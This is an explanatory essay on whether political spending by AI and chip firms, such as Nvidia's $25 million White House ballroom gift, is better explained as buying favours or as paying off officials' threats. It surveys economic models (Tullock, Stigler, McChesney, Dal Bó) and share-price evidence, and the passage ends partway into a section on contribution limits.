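# Defensive and Offensive Political Spending by AI Firms and Its Effect on Oversight

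## Two explanations of why firms spend money on politics

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) or make the chips it runs on now spend heavily on American politics, as do their executives and investors. This political spending includes hiring lobbyists, funding election campaigns and giving money to projects that officials care about. Economists and legal scholars have two main explanations of why firms in any industry do it. One is that firms pay for favours, such as a subsidy or a rule that keeps competitors out. The other is that firms pay to avoid losses that officials threaten to impose. The two explanations imply different dangers to government oversight of AI, but a single payment can often fit both.

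In October 2025, for example, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, committed $25 million to the ballroom that President Donald Trump was building at the White House with private donations. Trump had the power at the time to decide whether Nvidia could sell its more advanced chips in China. On December 8 he said it could sell one of them, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about the gift under oath to members of Congress a year after it was made. According to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026), he said that someone from the White House had contacted his team and presented options based on what others had done, and that Nvidia's board picked the top tier. He also said that Trump had not asked him personally and that there was "no relationship" between the gift and the chip decision.

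Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told reporters that the administration had solicited the gift and that the approval followed within a couple of months, according to The Asian Age's *US Lawmaker* (2026). *Nvidia's $25 million ballroom gift and chips in China* (LaForge, 2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, also a Democrat, called Huang's relationship with Trump a "case of corruption". That phrase does not specify whether the company or the officials acted corruptly. If firms buy favours, $25 million was a low price for a market that Huang had valued at about $50 billion. If officials extract payments, Trump's staff called a company with that much riding on his decision, and it did not dare refuse. It is also possible that Huang is right and the company simply gave. The dates are consistent with all three explanations.

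### The basic terms

In economics, rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. In the study of politics, it usually means income that government action creates. US sugar producers, for instance, were making about $1.6 billion a year around 2000 from a federal programme that kept out cheaper foreign sugar. *“Pay to Play” Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform* (McChesney, 2002) quotes a newspaper report that gives this figure. Fred McChesney, a professor of law and economics, did much to develop the second explanation.

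Rent-seeking is spending resources to obtain or keep a gain that government confers, as sugar growers do when they lobby to preserve the import limits. Regulatory capture means steering a regulator away from the public interest and towards the interest of the firms it regulates. McChesney gives the example of the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose trucking rules he considered an elaborate scheme of legal price fixing.

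A quasi-rent is a different kind of income, which government need not have created. It is the revenue above running costs that pays back an investment already made. Suppose a data centre cost $1 billion to build, earns $300 million a year and costs $100 million a year to run. The remaining $200 million is quasi-rent. An official could take nearly all of it without causing the owner to shut the data centre down, but nobody would build another one later.

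In rent extraction, an official makes or maintains a threat to impose a loss so that the target will pay to have it withdrawn. A single act of this kind is called a political shakedown. McChesney imagines Congress considering a tax of $1 on every six-pack of beer. Brewers would pay politicians up to the amount they stood to lose in exchange for forbearance, which is an official's decision not to use a power he or she holds. Illinois state legislators used the term "fetcher bill" for a bill that a member introduces only to fetch money or hospitality from the lobbyists who oppose it.

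McChesney compares rent-seeking to a contract, because the firm and the politician both gain while someone else, usually the consumer, bears the cost. He compares rent extraction to a tort, a wrong in which the politician gains at the firm's expense, because the firm is paying to avoid a threatened harm rather than to buy a favour. These payments are still often legal, since a campaign contribution is lawful even if the donor makes it reluctantly.

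Both explanations displaced an older one. According to Ginsburg's *A New Economic Theory of Regulation* (1999), for roughly eighty years from 1885 people widely accepted that government regulated industries to correct market failures such as natural monopoly. Then economists pointed out that some regulated industries, including trucking and airlines, had no plausible market failure to correct. By the early 1970s other explanations were appearing with some frequency. The older view still matters here because some rules do address a real harm, and a firm may spend money against those rules as readily as against rules that don't.

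### How the money travels

Firms in the United States have several ways to pay, and the law exposes some of them to public view much more than others.

- Lobbyists who work for a company must register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Quarterly reports show roughly how much the company spent, the issues and bills involved, and which chambers or agencies the lobbyists contacted. They do not name the individual officials.
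- A company's political action committee (PAC) collects voluntary donations from managers, employees and shareholders, and can typically give a federal candidate up to $5,000 per election. Its reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) are public. The company may not give its own funds to a federal candidate.
- A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It can take company money. In the case that opened the way, SpeechNow.org v. FEC, a federal appeals court reasoned that such committees pose no threat of corruption, as McChesney (2016), in *Doing Good, Doing Well or Doing…What?*, notes. Super PACs must name their donors, though a donor may itself be an organisation that keeps its own funders private.
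- Some non-profits, including "social welfare" organisations and trade associations, may run issue campaigns and do a certain amount of election work. With narrow exceptions they need not tell the public who pays for it.
- Gifts to officials' projects have no single federal disclosure rule. What the public learns depends on the route the money takes, and often on what the recipient chooses to publish.

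Nvidia's payments show that the route a company uses affects how visible its spending is. At a Senate hearing, Huang said he believed the company had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). Inaugural committees must report their donors to the FEC. Nvidia's $25 million gift for Trump's ballroom was far less visible because the company paid through a non-profit, the Trust for the National Mall, and requested anonymity. Huang told reporters in October 2025 that Nvidia had donated, but he didn't say how much. Two weeks later, the White House published a list of 37 donors that gave no amounts and left Nvidia out, Novaknown reports. The sum appeared on a confidential list obtained by The Washington Post, according to *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump's ballroom, Washington Post says* (Stanciuc,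 2026).

Most statistical work uses lobbying and PAC spending because both leave public records. If officials prefer to collect through projects and friendly non-profits, those records will understate rent extraction. They will also understate any favours that firms buy through the same routes.

### Offensive or defensive, and who started it

Arguments about political spending tend to confuse what the firm wants with whether the firm or the official started the exchange. Offensive spending aims to change the rules in the spender's favour, while defensive spending aims to stop or soften a change that would hurt the spender. Firms initiate both kinds and so do officials, so defensive spending is not always a response to a shakedown.

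| | The firm started the exchange | The official started the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Sugar growers lobby for limits on imports | A governor tells casino companies what a licence will cost them |
| Defensive | A bank lobbies against a bill whose sponsor wants it to pass | A legislator files a fetcher bill and waits for the lobbyists |

The sugar growers are clearly rent-seekers, and the legislator with the fetcher bill is clearly an extractor. The bank is harder to classify because the answer depends on the bill. Suppose a legislator proposes that AI developers pass an independent safety test before they release a powerful model. She wants the bill to pass and would refuse money to drop it. A developer that spends millions to defeat it is spending defensively, but nobody is extorting the developer. It may even have good reasons to oppose the bill, for instance that the test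 measures the wrong thing.

A bill can also bring in money that its author never sought. In 1987 Jim Leach, a Republican congressman from Iowa, introduced a bill to curb speculation in financial futures. Within about a day he learned that Chicago's commodity traders were trying to defeat it, and an Illinois colleague told him it was shaping up as a classic fetcher. Cardiss Collins, an Illinois Democrat who had received $24,500 from the industry's PACs, was one of the first members to defend the traders. McChesney cites this as an example of fetching, but it could equally have been a sincere bill that other politicians found profitable to oppose. The money and the bill's failure are consistent with both explanations.

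Offensive spending is no more reliable as a sign of whether the public will benefit or be harmed. A company may lobby for a rule because it will profit, and the rule may still be good for the public. An AI developer that already tests its models carefully would gain if the law required its rivals to do the same, and the public might gain too. In 1993 Citicorp, then the largest US banking company, had eight registered lobbyists and six law firms in Washington. McChesney argues that most of this effort went into getting permission to compete in various markets. That is offensive spending, since it seeks a change in the rules, but more competition generally helps customers. The newspaper report he relies on instead emphasizes that the lobbyists spent most of their time blocking and weakening changes that could hurt the bank. We can't tell from either description whether the blocked changes would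 have protected borrowers.

It is also hard to observe who started an exchange. A firm that knows an official is collecting for a project may volunteer before anyone calls, and an official with enough power over a firm may never need to make a threat. Huang testified that the White House made first contact, which would place the ballroom gift in the right-hand column of the table. But a request alone is not a threat, and by his account the gift was not part of an exchange.

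Management scholars draw a similar distinction, but only about what the firm wants. Baysinger in 1984, and Oliver and Holzinger in 2008, distinguished political strategies that maintain a firm's political environment from those that alter it. *A study of firm motivations to invest in strategic political management*, a thesis on the Texas natural gas industry from 1999 to 2009, builds on this work by defining defensive strategies as those that protect an existing competitive advantage and offensive strategies as those that create a new one. In that industry, regulatory uncertainty made firms more likely to spend defensively. Firms with larger asset inventories were more likely to spend offensively, but uncertainty weakened that tendency.

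The result on uncertainty may point to rent extraction, which depends on keeping firms unsure what will happen to them. But honest regulators who are still deciding also create uncertainty. Evidence from one industry in one state is not enough to distinguish these explanations, and the study's categories do not include who acted first.

### Better or worse than what?

Lawyers have long faced a version of this problem in distinguishing bribery from extortion. The legal scholar James Lindgren, whose main article on the subject appeared in 1993, defined bribery as "a corrupt benefit given or received to influence official action" (quoted in McChesney 2016). That definition also covers a good deal of extortion. Lindgren separates the two by asking what treatment the payer was due. Someone who pays for better treatment than that is bribing, while someone who pays to avoid worse treatment is a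 victim of extortion. The baseline is the treatment a firm is entitled to without paying.

The test works well when everyone agrees on what the payer is due. A restaurant that has passed its hygiene inspection is due a certificate, so an inspector who demands cash for it is committing extortion. If a restaurant with rats in the kitchen pays him the same sum for a certificate, the payment is a bribe. Someone who saw only the payment could not tell extortion from bribery.

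In politics the baseline is usually the very thing in dispute. Take Nvidia in October 2025. Measured against the rules then in force, the company had no permission to sell the H200 in China, so permission was a favour. Measured against the years before Washington restricted such exports, the controls had taken away a market, and permission gave part of it back. Huang himself had said that missing out on China would be a "tremendous loss", which is how people talk about something they think of as theirs. A third baseline is what a disinterested official would have decided on the merits. In his written testimony, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, argued that the nation is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. If he is right, approval was simply the correct decision. If the sales endanger national security, it was a favour at any price. So nobody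 can classify the payment without first taking a view on export policy. (Neither label would amount to a finding of crime, which requires proof of corrupt intent.)

McChesney's own examples depend on the same choice. He treats the conviction of Edwin Edwards, a former governor of Louisiana who took payments for riverboat casino licences, as a case of extraction. That is natural if people have a right to run casinos, but if a licence is a privilege, the operators were buying one. He also lists gambling companies, drug makers and gun-rights groups among the interests that mostly want only to be left alone. His baseline is therefore an unregulated market. That may be reasonable for beer or cosmetics, but it is much less reasonable for a product that can injure people who never bought it, where being left alone is worth money because others bear the cost.

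### What depends on the answer

If firms mostly pay for favours, the main danger is a regulator too weak to resist them, and limits on political money look attractive. The main danger changes if firms mostly pay for protection, because officials can then use a regulator's powers against anyone who does not pay. McChesney argues that payments that buy off harmful legislation leave the public better off than the legislation would have, so a law that blocked all payments could do more harm than good. This argument holds only where the legislation is harmful, since payments that buy off a sound safety rule would leave the public worse off.

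Licensing makes the problem worse because officials can either sell a licence or withhold it. McChesney quotes Adam Smith's remark that the English crown seemed to have kept its power to grant charters "rather for extorting money from the subject" than for any better purpose. An oversight body (a public or publicly authorised organisation that inspects, licenses, audits or sanctions AI developers) might hold a comparable power over products worth billions of dollars. A developer that captured such a body could get an unsafe model approved, and an official who controlled it could delay a safe model until the developer paid. Taking powers away from the body would protect developers from that official but leave the body less able to stop a dangerous release.

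## What the economic models predict

A single payment can fit either a defensive or an offensive explanation, but a long record of payments may fit one better than the other. Economists have modelled both, and their models differ on who acts first, who collects the money and what happens to share prices. The predictions are nearly the same on several other points, which limits what can be concluded from the evidence.

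### Paying for favours

Economists used to measure the harm from a monopoly or a tariff mainly by the purchases that higher prices discouraged. By this measure the harm was tiny. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* mentions an estimate of about 0.1 percent of gross national product for the United States in the 1950s. In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted 2008), the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that this measure leaves out the effort firms put into winning a tariff or stopping one. That effort is a pure cost to society, like a burglar's tools and a homeowner's locks, whereas a stolen television gives the burglar something like what the owner loses.

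Tullock later modelled how much firms would spend when n of them compete for a licence worth R. No firm gets its money back, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) dates this "Tullock lottery" to 1980 and contrasts it with an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender is certain to win.

A firm that spends x, when all the firms together spend X, can expect to make Rx/X − x. It gains by spending more until an extra dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when R(X − x)/X² = 1. If the firms are identical, X is simply nx, and each firm spends

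x = R(n − 1)/n².

Two rivals competing for a licence worth 100 spend 25 each, or 50 in all. Each has an even chance of winning, so each gains 25 on average after spending. Four rivals spend 18.75 each, or 75 in all, and the average gain falls to 6.25. With many rivals, total spending is nearly equal to the value of the licence.

These amounts depend heavily on the rules of the contest. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the payoffs when a parameter, τ, controls how decisive spending is. The lottery above has τ = 1, and at τ = 2 or more the rivals use up the entire prize. Tullock noticed that the simple solution fails when spending becomes too decisive, because no fixed sum is then a firm's best choice. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) solves a two-player version of this problem, in which raising one of the contest's parameters increases effort until the players start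 to randomise, then reduces it. In the classic lottery, firms spend the same share of a large prize as of a small one, but *Success functions in large contests* (2024) shows that if the cost of effort rises with its square, the share grows with the prize and can exceed 100 percent. The value of the favour a firm wanted therefore cannot be inferred from its spending without knowing how the contest worked.

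Tullock's lottery takes the prize as given. George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" tried to explain why officials would offer one. He treated regulation as a product that governments supply and industries demand. According to Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, he thought that businesses wanted four things from the state: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules that hold back substitutes or help complementary products, and fixed prices. Subsidies were usually not their first choice, because new firms could enter the industry and claim a share. On this reasoning, an established AI developer should prefer an expensive licensing requirement to a grant. Stigler argued that industries often get the rules they want because each has a lot at stake, while most voters have little reason to learn about those rules.

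Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that states where railways carried freight over shorter distances, and so competed more with trucks, had stricter limits on truck weights, which suggested that railways had influenced the rules. But Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with long freight hauls may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. Stigler also assumed that what helps an industry hurts the public, although a rule can help both. Within a decade, Congress and regulators had removed many of the entry barriers in airlines and trucking that his theory was meant to explain. Sam Peltzman's 1976 version, in which regulators weigh the support they can get from consumers as well as from industry and no group gets everything it wants, is easier to defend.

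### Paying for protection

In Stigler's theory, officials mostly respond to what industries ask for. In McChesney's *Rent extraction and rent creation in the economic theory of regulation* (1987), officials can act first, for example by threatening a tax.

Suppose producers will supply a quantity Q at a price of P = 2 + Q, and buyers will take it at P = 10 − Q, with prices in dollars and quantities in millions of units. The market settles where the two prices are equal, at 4 million units and a price of $6. An official then proposes a tax of $2 a unit.

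| | No tax | Tax of $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 4 million | 3 million |
| Price buyers pay | $6 | $7 |
| Price sellers keep | $6 | $5 |
| Producers' surplus | $8 million | $4.5 million |
| Buyers' surplus | $8 million | $4.5 million |
| Tax revenue | none | $6 million |

The tax would cut producers' surplus, the amount sellers receive above their running costs, by $3.5 million, so sellers would pay up to that amount to stop it. The official may well prefer a smaller payment from them to the $6 million in tax revenue, because the payment goes to his campaign and the revenue goes to the treasury.

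**Sunk investment.** The official can take more from producers who have already built their plants. Suppose the plants can make exactly 4 million units, at a running cost of $4 each. The price is still $6, and the surplus is still $8 million. All of that surplus is now quasi-rent, and the same tax takes all of it without reducing output, so the producers would pay up to $8 million to avoid it. D. Eric Schansberg, reviewing McChesney's book for the Independent Institute, writes that officials tend to sell favours where buyers can't easily go elsewhere, and to extract payments where producers can't.

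Data centres are among the least mobile forms of capital. But Sidak (1998), in *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*, argues that a new industry with little capital should attract few threats, because officials have little to take from it. He expected them to target successful innovators and gave Microsoft as an example.

**Credibility.** Firms will pay to stop a threatened policy only if they believe officials might carry it out. If the producers in the example think that the tax has a 40 percent chance of passing and surviving in court, they should pay at most $1.4 million. Officials may therefore have to carry out a threat occasionally to keep their threats credible. McChesney (1998), in *High Plains Drifters*, quotes Tullock's comparison with the Cosa Nostra, which occasionally burns down the building of someone who hasn't paid.

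Sidak thought that firms would often do better to refuse and go to court. In the 1990s, local telephone companies persuaded a federal appeals court to strike down pricing rules they considered confiscatory, though the Supreme Court restored the regulator's authority over pricing in 1999. Schansberg thinks producers have reason to doubt a legislator's threat to impose a tax, because the legislator would gain little personally from the revenue and may lose votes over it.

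McChesney expects officials to leave firms enough money to keep investing, so that officials can take more later. His best example is product-liability legislation, which Congress debated year after year without passing. Manufacturers gave money in the hope of limiting lawsuits, and trial lawyers gave money to prevent those limits. Ralph Nader called the bill "a PAC annuity for members of Congress". Californians call a fetcher bill, meaning one introduced to draw contributions, a "milker bill", while others speak of "juice bills" or "cash cows".

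*Shakedown at Gucci Gulch*, by McCaffery and Cohen, describes a similar pattern with the federal estate tax. Wealthy families wanted to abolish the tax, while insurers and estate planners earned money from helping people avoid it. Congress voted on repeal repeatedly but kept falling just short of making it permanent. McCaffery and Cohen think legislators can raise the most money this way when few voters care, at least two rich groups are on opposite sides, and any final decision would last. Groups won't pay much to influence a law that the next Congress will undo. McCaffery and Cohen do not claim to know how much of politics follows this pattern, and they accept that legislators sometimes act on principle.

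**Organisation.** The buyers in the tax example also stand to lose $3.5 million, but they are too numerous and scattered for an official to collect from them. McChesney imagines a tax of $1 on each of 285 million Americans. If each person paid 25 cents to avoid it, each member of Congress could receive about $133,000, but collecting the money would cost more than it raised. Gun owners are also numerous and scattered, but the National Rifle Association has already collected their money. McChesney argues that the association's existence makes threats of gun control more frequent, even if it also helps to defeat them. Officials can collect even more easily from an industry with a handful of very large firms, because they have only a few firms to contact.

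### Threats against officials

Firms can threaten officials too. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models policymakers who are honest and want to be re-elected, so they always choose good policies when there are no pressure groups. Once a group can harass them, they do so only in some circumstances. Di Tella told ProMarket that he had known good people in government who took no money and still could not deliver good regulation. Reformers who took on powerful interests faced smear campaigns or long lawsuits, often without their parties' support.

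*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models groups that influence officials with both bribes and threats. The title, Spanish for "silver or lead", refers to the choice that drug cartels gave Colombian judges. Suppose an official would do a corrupt favour only for a bribe of at least 10, given his conscience and the risk of getting caught. If the group can also threaten him with a punishment that he would pay 6 to avoid, a bribe of 4 is enough. He gives in when b ≥ c − p, where b is the bribe, c is the smallest bribe he would accept without a threat, and p is what he would pay to avoid the punishment. The threat leaves him 6 worse off whether he accepts or refuses, so able people become less willing to take the job.

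In the model, threats make bribes smaller and capture more common, because influence becomes worthwhile for groups with less at stake. Officials who control more resources also attract more pressure. A group has to carry out its threat only if the official refuses, so a threat that works may not appear in spending records.

The punishment can be legal and nonviolent. Dal Bó and colleagues include negative advertising that groups pay for. A super PAC with a large budget could frighten legislators who have never received money from it, and its spending against one of them may serve as a warning to the rest. Here private interests coerce officials, the reverse of a shakedown, so a firm could coerce one politician while another shakes it down.

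Tullock wondered why political spending was so small compared with what government can give or take away. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that threats keep the price of influence down. Sidak, explaining why extraction yields so little, suggested that officials fear exposure, that their threats are weak, and that the count omits donations from a firm's lawyers and lobbyists. Small sums are therefore poor evidence for either explanation, and poor evidence that firms lack influence.

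### Where the predictions differ

The table shows what each explanation implies for six things researchers can try to observe. The last column gives reasons an observation might mislead.

| | If firms mostly buy favours | If officials mostly sell protection | Why the evidence may be unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | A firm asks for a rule or an exemption | An official announces or hints at a loss | Firms may pay before a threat comes, and officials also propose bills they want to pass |
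| Who gets the money | Officials who can deliver the favour | Officials who can impose the loss, including hostile ones | A committee chair can often do both |
| Whether rival firms pay together | Together for an industry-wide favour, separately for a single licence | Together against an industry-wide threat, separately if an official singles one out | The answer depends more on how many firms the measure affects than on the motive |
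| Share prices | The winner's price rises as the favour becomes likely | Prices fall with the threat and recover only partly when it lapses | Investors may foresee the payment, or fear that a sincere bill will return |
| Limits on giving | Firms that expect to win oppose them | Firms that expect demands welcome them | Rivals in an expensive contest would welcome them too |
| Bills that keep returning without passing | Rare, since a firm wants its favour settled | Common, since each return brings in money | Evenly matched opponents can also produce deadlock |

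Schansberg objects to McChesney's extraction theory because the money doesn't always go to the politician who made the threat. When Charles Schumer, a Democrat from New York, proposed gun control, the gun lobby gave money to members who opposed it. Schumer had no obvious financial reason to help his opponents raise funds. Extraction explains the case only if some members of Congress deliberately create threats for others to profit from, or if the parties share the proceeds. Donations to an industry's longtime allies are therefore weak evidence of extraction, and a payment to a legislator who proposed a hostile bill and dropped it after being paid would be much stronger.

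The share-price prediction, which McChesney tested on drug companies, follows from the tax example. If investors are sure that the tax will pass, the producers' surplus falls from $8 million to $4.5 million, and the value of their shares falls with it. If the producers then pay $2 million to have the tax dropped, the surplus recovers only to $6 million because of the payment. If investors expected this outcome from the start, the value would fall by $2 million on the first day and never rebound. A bill that legislators meant to pass, but that failed narrowly, could also leave a lasting loss, since it might pass next time.

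McChesney treats donors' support for limits on giving as a sign that they feel pressured to give. Nelson Rockefeller thanked Congress for laws that limited how much his family could contribute, and Max Palevsky, a California donor, gave $1 million to a campaign for limits, hoping they would bar him from writing such cheques again. The contest model gives donors another reason to support limits. If a law capped spending at 5 for each of the four rivals competing for a licence worth 100, each would still have a one-in-four chance of winning, but their average gain would rise from 6.25 to 20. McChesney also cites bond dealers who agreed in 1993 to stop making large contributions, but they had been giving to win bond business, so they fit the contest model better than his own.

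A mild cap on political contributions can also increase their total. In Drazen, Limão and Stratmann's model in *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation*, such a cap improves a lobby's bargaining position with a politician, which makes lobbying more rewarding and leads more lobbies to form.

Bills can recur for innocent reasons or because of lobbyists' own incentives, which have little to do with politicians' demands. Sidak notes that lobbyists lose work when a dispute ends and want to stay on good terms with officials they will meet again on behalf of other clients, so they may not push very hard for a final settlement.

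Defensive spending doesn't appear in the table because it fits both explanations. A firm that won a favour years ago will pay to keep it, which Tollison (2012), in a survey of research on rent-seeking, calls "rent protection". Evidence about who moved first would best distinguish the two explanations, but it is hard to find. McCaffery and Cohen also consider who moved first the crucial question, because whether a firm is missing a gain or suffering a loss depends on the baseline.

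### Does paying to avoid harm help the public?

McChesney's claim that payments for protection can benefit the public assumes a "second-best world", where politicians can and do threaten people's wealth. The tax example supports him up to a point. Without the tax, producers and buyers have a combined surplus of $16 million. With it, they have $9 million and the treasury has $6 million, so $1 million is lost. If the producers pay $2 million to stop the tax, that payment is only a transfer, and the public as a whole avoids the $1 million loss.

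If each unit does $2 of damage to people who neither make it nor buy it, the damage without the tax is $8 million and society is left with $8 million. With the tax, output is lower, the damage is $6 million, and society is left with $9 million. Blocking the tax now costs the public $1 million. It would break even if the damage were $1 a unit. The producers would pay up to $3.5 million to block the tax with or without this damage, so we can't tell from the size of their payment whether it was good for anyone else.

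McChesney's examples mostly avoid this problem. He cites Gary Becker and Stigler's observation that bribes that weakened Nazi Germany's laws against Jews would have improved welfare, which everyone can agree on because the laws were evil. His other main example is price controls on prescription drugs, where whether blocking them improves welfare depends on how one weighs cheaper medicine now against fewer new medicines later. For a proposed AI safety rule, it depends on how likely a model is to injure outsiders, how badly, and whether the rule would prevent it. It doesn't depend on whether the rule's sponsor is also using the threat to raise money.

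Another weakness of the argument is that it compares paying with suffering the tax only after the threat has been made. A legislator who files a bill only to collect money would not file it if collecting were impossible, so effective limits on payments would spare the public both the tax and the shakedown. McChesney replies that some harmful measures, such as drug price controls, appeal to voters and would pass if the industry could not pay. He also expects limits to push payments into other forms, such as jobs or gifts to a politician's favourite causes, which waste more than cash does. His claim therefore requires a threat that is harmful and that the official would carry out even if payment were impossible.

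Even then, protection money does harm beyond the payment itself. McChesney compares extraction to the "mud farmers" in a William Faulkner novel, who plough up and soak a road at night and charge drivers the next day to pull their cars out. The drivers lose time as well as money. In the tax example, if lobbyists' and executives' time costs more than $1 million, stopping the tax does more damage than the tax would have done. Investors who expect repeated demands may never build the plant.

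### Can the theory explain any payment?

Critics can fairly complain that almost any outcome can be interpreted as extraction. If a bill dies, proponents can say that the firms paid enough to stop it. If it passes, they can say that the firms paid too little, or that the official was keeping his threats credible. If nobody made a threat, they can say that it was implicit. McChesney uses extraction to explain laws against drugs and prostitution, which he thinks persist partly because police can profit from them. Sidak notes that successful shakedowns rarely reach a court because the firm has settled. McChesney admitted that he had no "compelling evidence" that extraction was more common than the creation of favours, though he thought it probably was.

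The theory that firms buy favours has the same weakness, because someone who assumes that every rule benefits whoever lobbied for it will find capture in every rule. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) considered the economists' version of capture theory the most promising available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence.

Both theories also have difficulty explaining why officials give up their powers. If a power is valuable because an official can sell its use, he should keep it. But Anderson and Zanardi, in *Political Pressure Deflection*, note that since 1934 US politicians have moved much of trade policy into administrative procedures. They suggest that incumbents do this to make it harder for challengers to mount viable campaigns. That may be right, but a theory is difficult to refute if its proponents add a new motive whenever an official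 behaves unexpectedly.

Researchers can test each explanation by deciding in advance what would count against it. A sponsor who refuses money and keeps pushing her bill is not extracting anything. If firms' share prices fully recover after a threat that investors took seriously, the firms probably paid little to end it. It is hard to say that a firm is buying a favour when it pays only to keep a permission its competitors have for free. These tests would leave many payments unclassified, including some of the largest, but they could show that one of the explanations was wrong about a particular case.

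## Statistical studies of share prices, lobbying and contributions

Share prices offer one way to test the two explanations, because shareholders bear the cost of whatever a company pays officials and keep whatever it gains from them, even when there is no public record of the payments. Other studies compare companies' political spending with the decisions they later get. Most of this work covers the drug and energy industries, and hardly any of it includes data on who approached whom.

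### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. The researcher takes a period before the news and fits a line relating the share's daily return, R, to the market's return, M:

R = α + βM.

Here β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and α is its average drift. The abnormal return on the day of the news is the actual return minus the predicted return, or R − (α + βM). Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2, and the share falls 3 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent. The predicted return is a gain of 1.2 percent, so the abnormal return is −4.2 percent. For a company worth $50 billion, that is a loss of $2.1 billion. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days, average them across the affected companies, and check whether the result is larger than ordinary fluctuations would produce.

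*Event Studies*, a guide to the method, points out that an abnormal return only describes how far a share's return differed from the predicted return. To attribute that difference to a bill, the researcher also has to argue that nothing else moved those shares at the time.

The method assumes that investors react quickly to news, which is doubtful for legislation. *Legislating Stock Prices* (Cohen, Diether and Malloy, 2012) studied the behaviour of legislators whose constituents included the companies a bill would affect. A portfolio based on that behaviour earned abnormal returns of more than 0.9 percent a month after the legislation passed, so investors had been slow to work out what it meant. A study of two or three days around a vote could miss much of the effect.

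As in the tax example, a company that pays to end a threat suffers a lasting loss, and fear that the threat will return adds to it. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and an official proposes a rule that would cost it $30 million. If investors give the rule an even chance, the company's value falls to $85 million. The company pays $4 million, the official drops the rule, and investors see a 10 percent chance that it will come back. The value then recovers only to $93 million. The lasting loss is

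k + qL = 4 + (0.1 × 30) = $7 million,

where k is the payment, L is the loss the rule would cause, and q is the chance of its return. An event study can measure the $7 million but cannot divide it between k and qL. A company that paid nothing would show the same loss if investors put the chance of the rule's return at about 23 percent.

### Threats made and withdrawn

Beck, Hoskins and Connolly (1992), in *Rent Extraction through Political Extortion*, tested the theory directly. If firms pay to end threats, they should be poorer after politicians propose legislation and then withdraw it, and McChesney reports that the statistical evidence supports this prediction. This is the right comparison, but a lasting loss shows only that k + qL is above zero. Evidence that the companies that paid most also lost most would be more convincing.

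McChesney ran a similar test on drug companies, which President Bill Clinton's proposed health care reform threatened with price controls. According to Sidak, the companies' shares lost value between Clinton's election in November 1992 and September 1994, when Democrats announced they were dropping the legislation for the moment. The loss persisted even after Republicans won control of Congress that November. McChesney concluded that the companies had paid to defeat the plan.

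The Republican victory is the most useful part of this test because it should have made the plan's return much less likely. If fear of another attempt had been holding the shares down, they should have risen. But investors may have expected both the plan's failure and the Republican victory, in which case any recovery would have started earlier. A loss over nearly two years is also hard to attribute to one cause. Health insurers were bargaining harder over drug prices in those years, which would have reduced the companies' value whatever happened in Congress.

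Sara Fisher Ellison and Wallace Mullin (2001), in *Gradual Incorporation of Information*, dealt with the timing problem in the same episode. They fitted a path to drug companies' market-adjusted share prices instead of picking a few important days. The path could fall or stay level but not rise, which suits a threat that investors learn about gradually. They found that the shares fell substantially as the reform took shape. Their study measures the build-up of the threat, so it cannot show whether the companies paid to end it.

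Payments to politicians could account for the lasting loss only if they were very large. *Lobbying Expenditures and Campaign Contributions by the Pharmaceutical and Health Product Industry* (Olivier Wouters, 2020) reports that from 1999 to 2018 the industry spent $4.7 billion on federal lobbying. It also gave $414 million to federal candidates, parties and outside groups, and $877 million to state candidates and committees. The total averages about $300 million a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, paying that amount every year forever has a present value of $6 billion. If drug shares were worth $200 billion in total, a permanent loss of 10 percent would be $20 billion, more than three times as much. Recorded payments therefore cannot explain a large lasting loss, even at the higher spending levels of later decades.

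The companies may also have given up revenue by charging less for drugs. Sara Fisher Ellison and Catherine Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, classified drug makers by how vulnerable they were to price regulation. The more vulnerable companies were more likely to take steps to prevent it, in particular by settling on a common percentage price increase in 1993. They were trying to show that Congress did not need to act, whereas companies normally coordinate prices to raise them.

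*Media, Political Pressure, and the Firm* (Erfle and McMillan, 1990) examined oil companies' pricing during the energy crisis of the late 1970s, using television coverage of the crisis as a measure of political pressure. It compared the price of home heating oil, which voters buy, with that of a heavier fuel sold mostly to industry. When coverage was intense, the largest companies held down the price of heating oil. Smaller companies had less reason to, since they were less likely to appear on the news.

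Both studies provide good evidence that companies will give up income to avoid a threatened law, but the money went to customers. An official who threatened price controls because he wanted cheaper drugs got some of what he wanted without passing a law, and most people would call that successful regulation. If he only wanted credit from voters, he was closer to McChesney's extractor, but the prices would look the same in both cases.

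Wouters's figures include another kind of defensive spending that extraction does not explain well. Drug companies gave heavily to committees campaigning over state ballot measures on drug prices. Voters decide these measures, so once one is on the ballot, no legislator can withdraw it in return for a payment. At the federal level, the industry favoured senior legislators who help to write health laws, which is consistent with either explanation.

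### When the rules on giving change

A law that stops companies from paying politicians should help those that pay unwillingly and hurt those that are getting a bargain. Congress provided a test in 2002 when it banned soft money, the unlimited sums that American companies could give to the national parties. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) estimates that companies, unions and other associations gave about $380 million directly from their treasuries in the 2000 election cycle, mostly as soft money.

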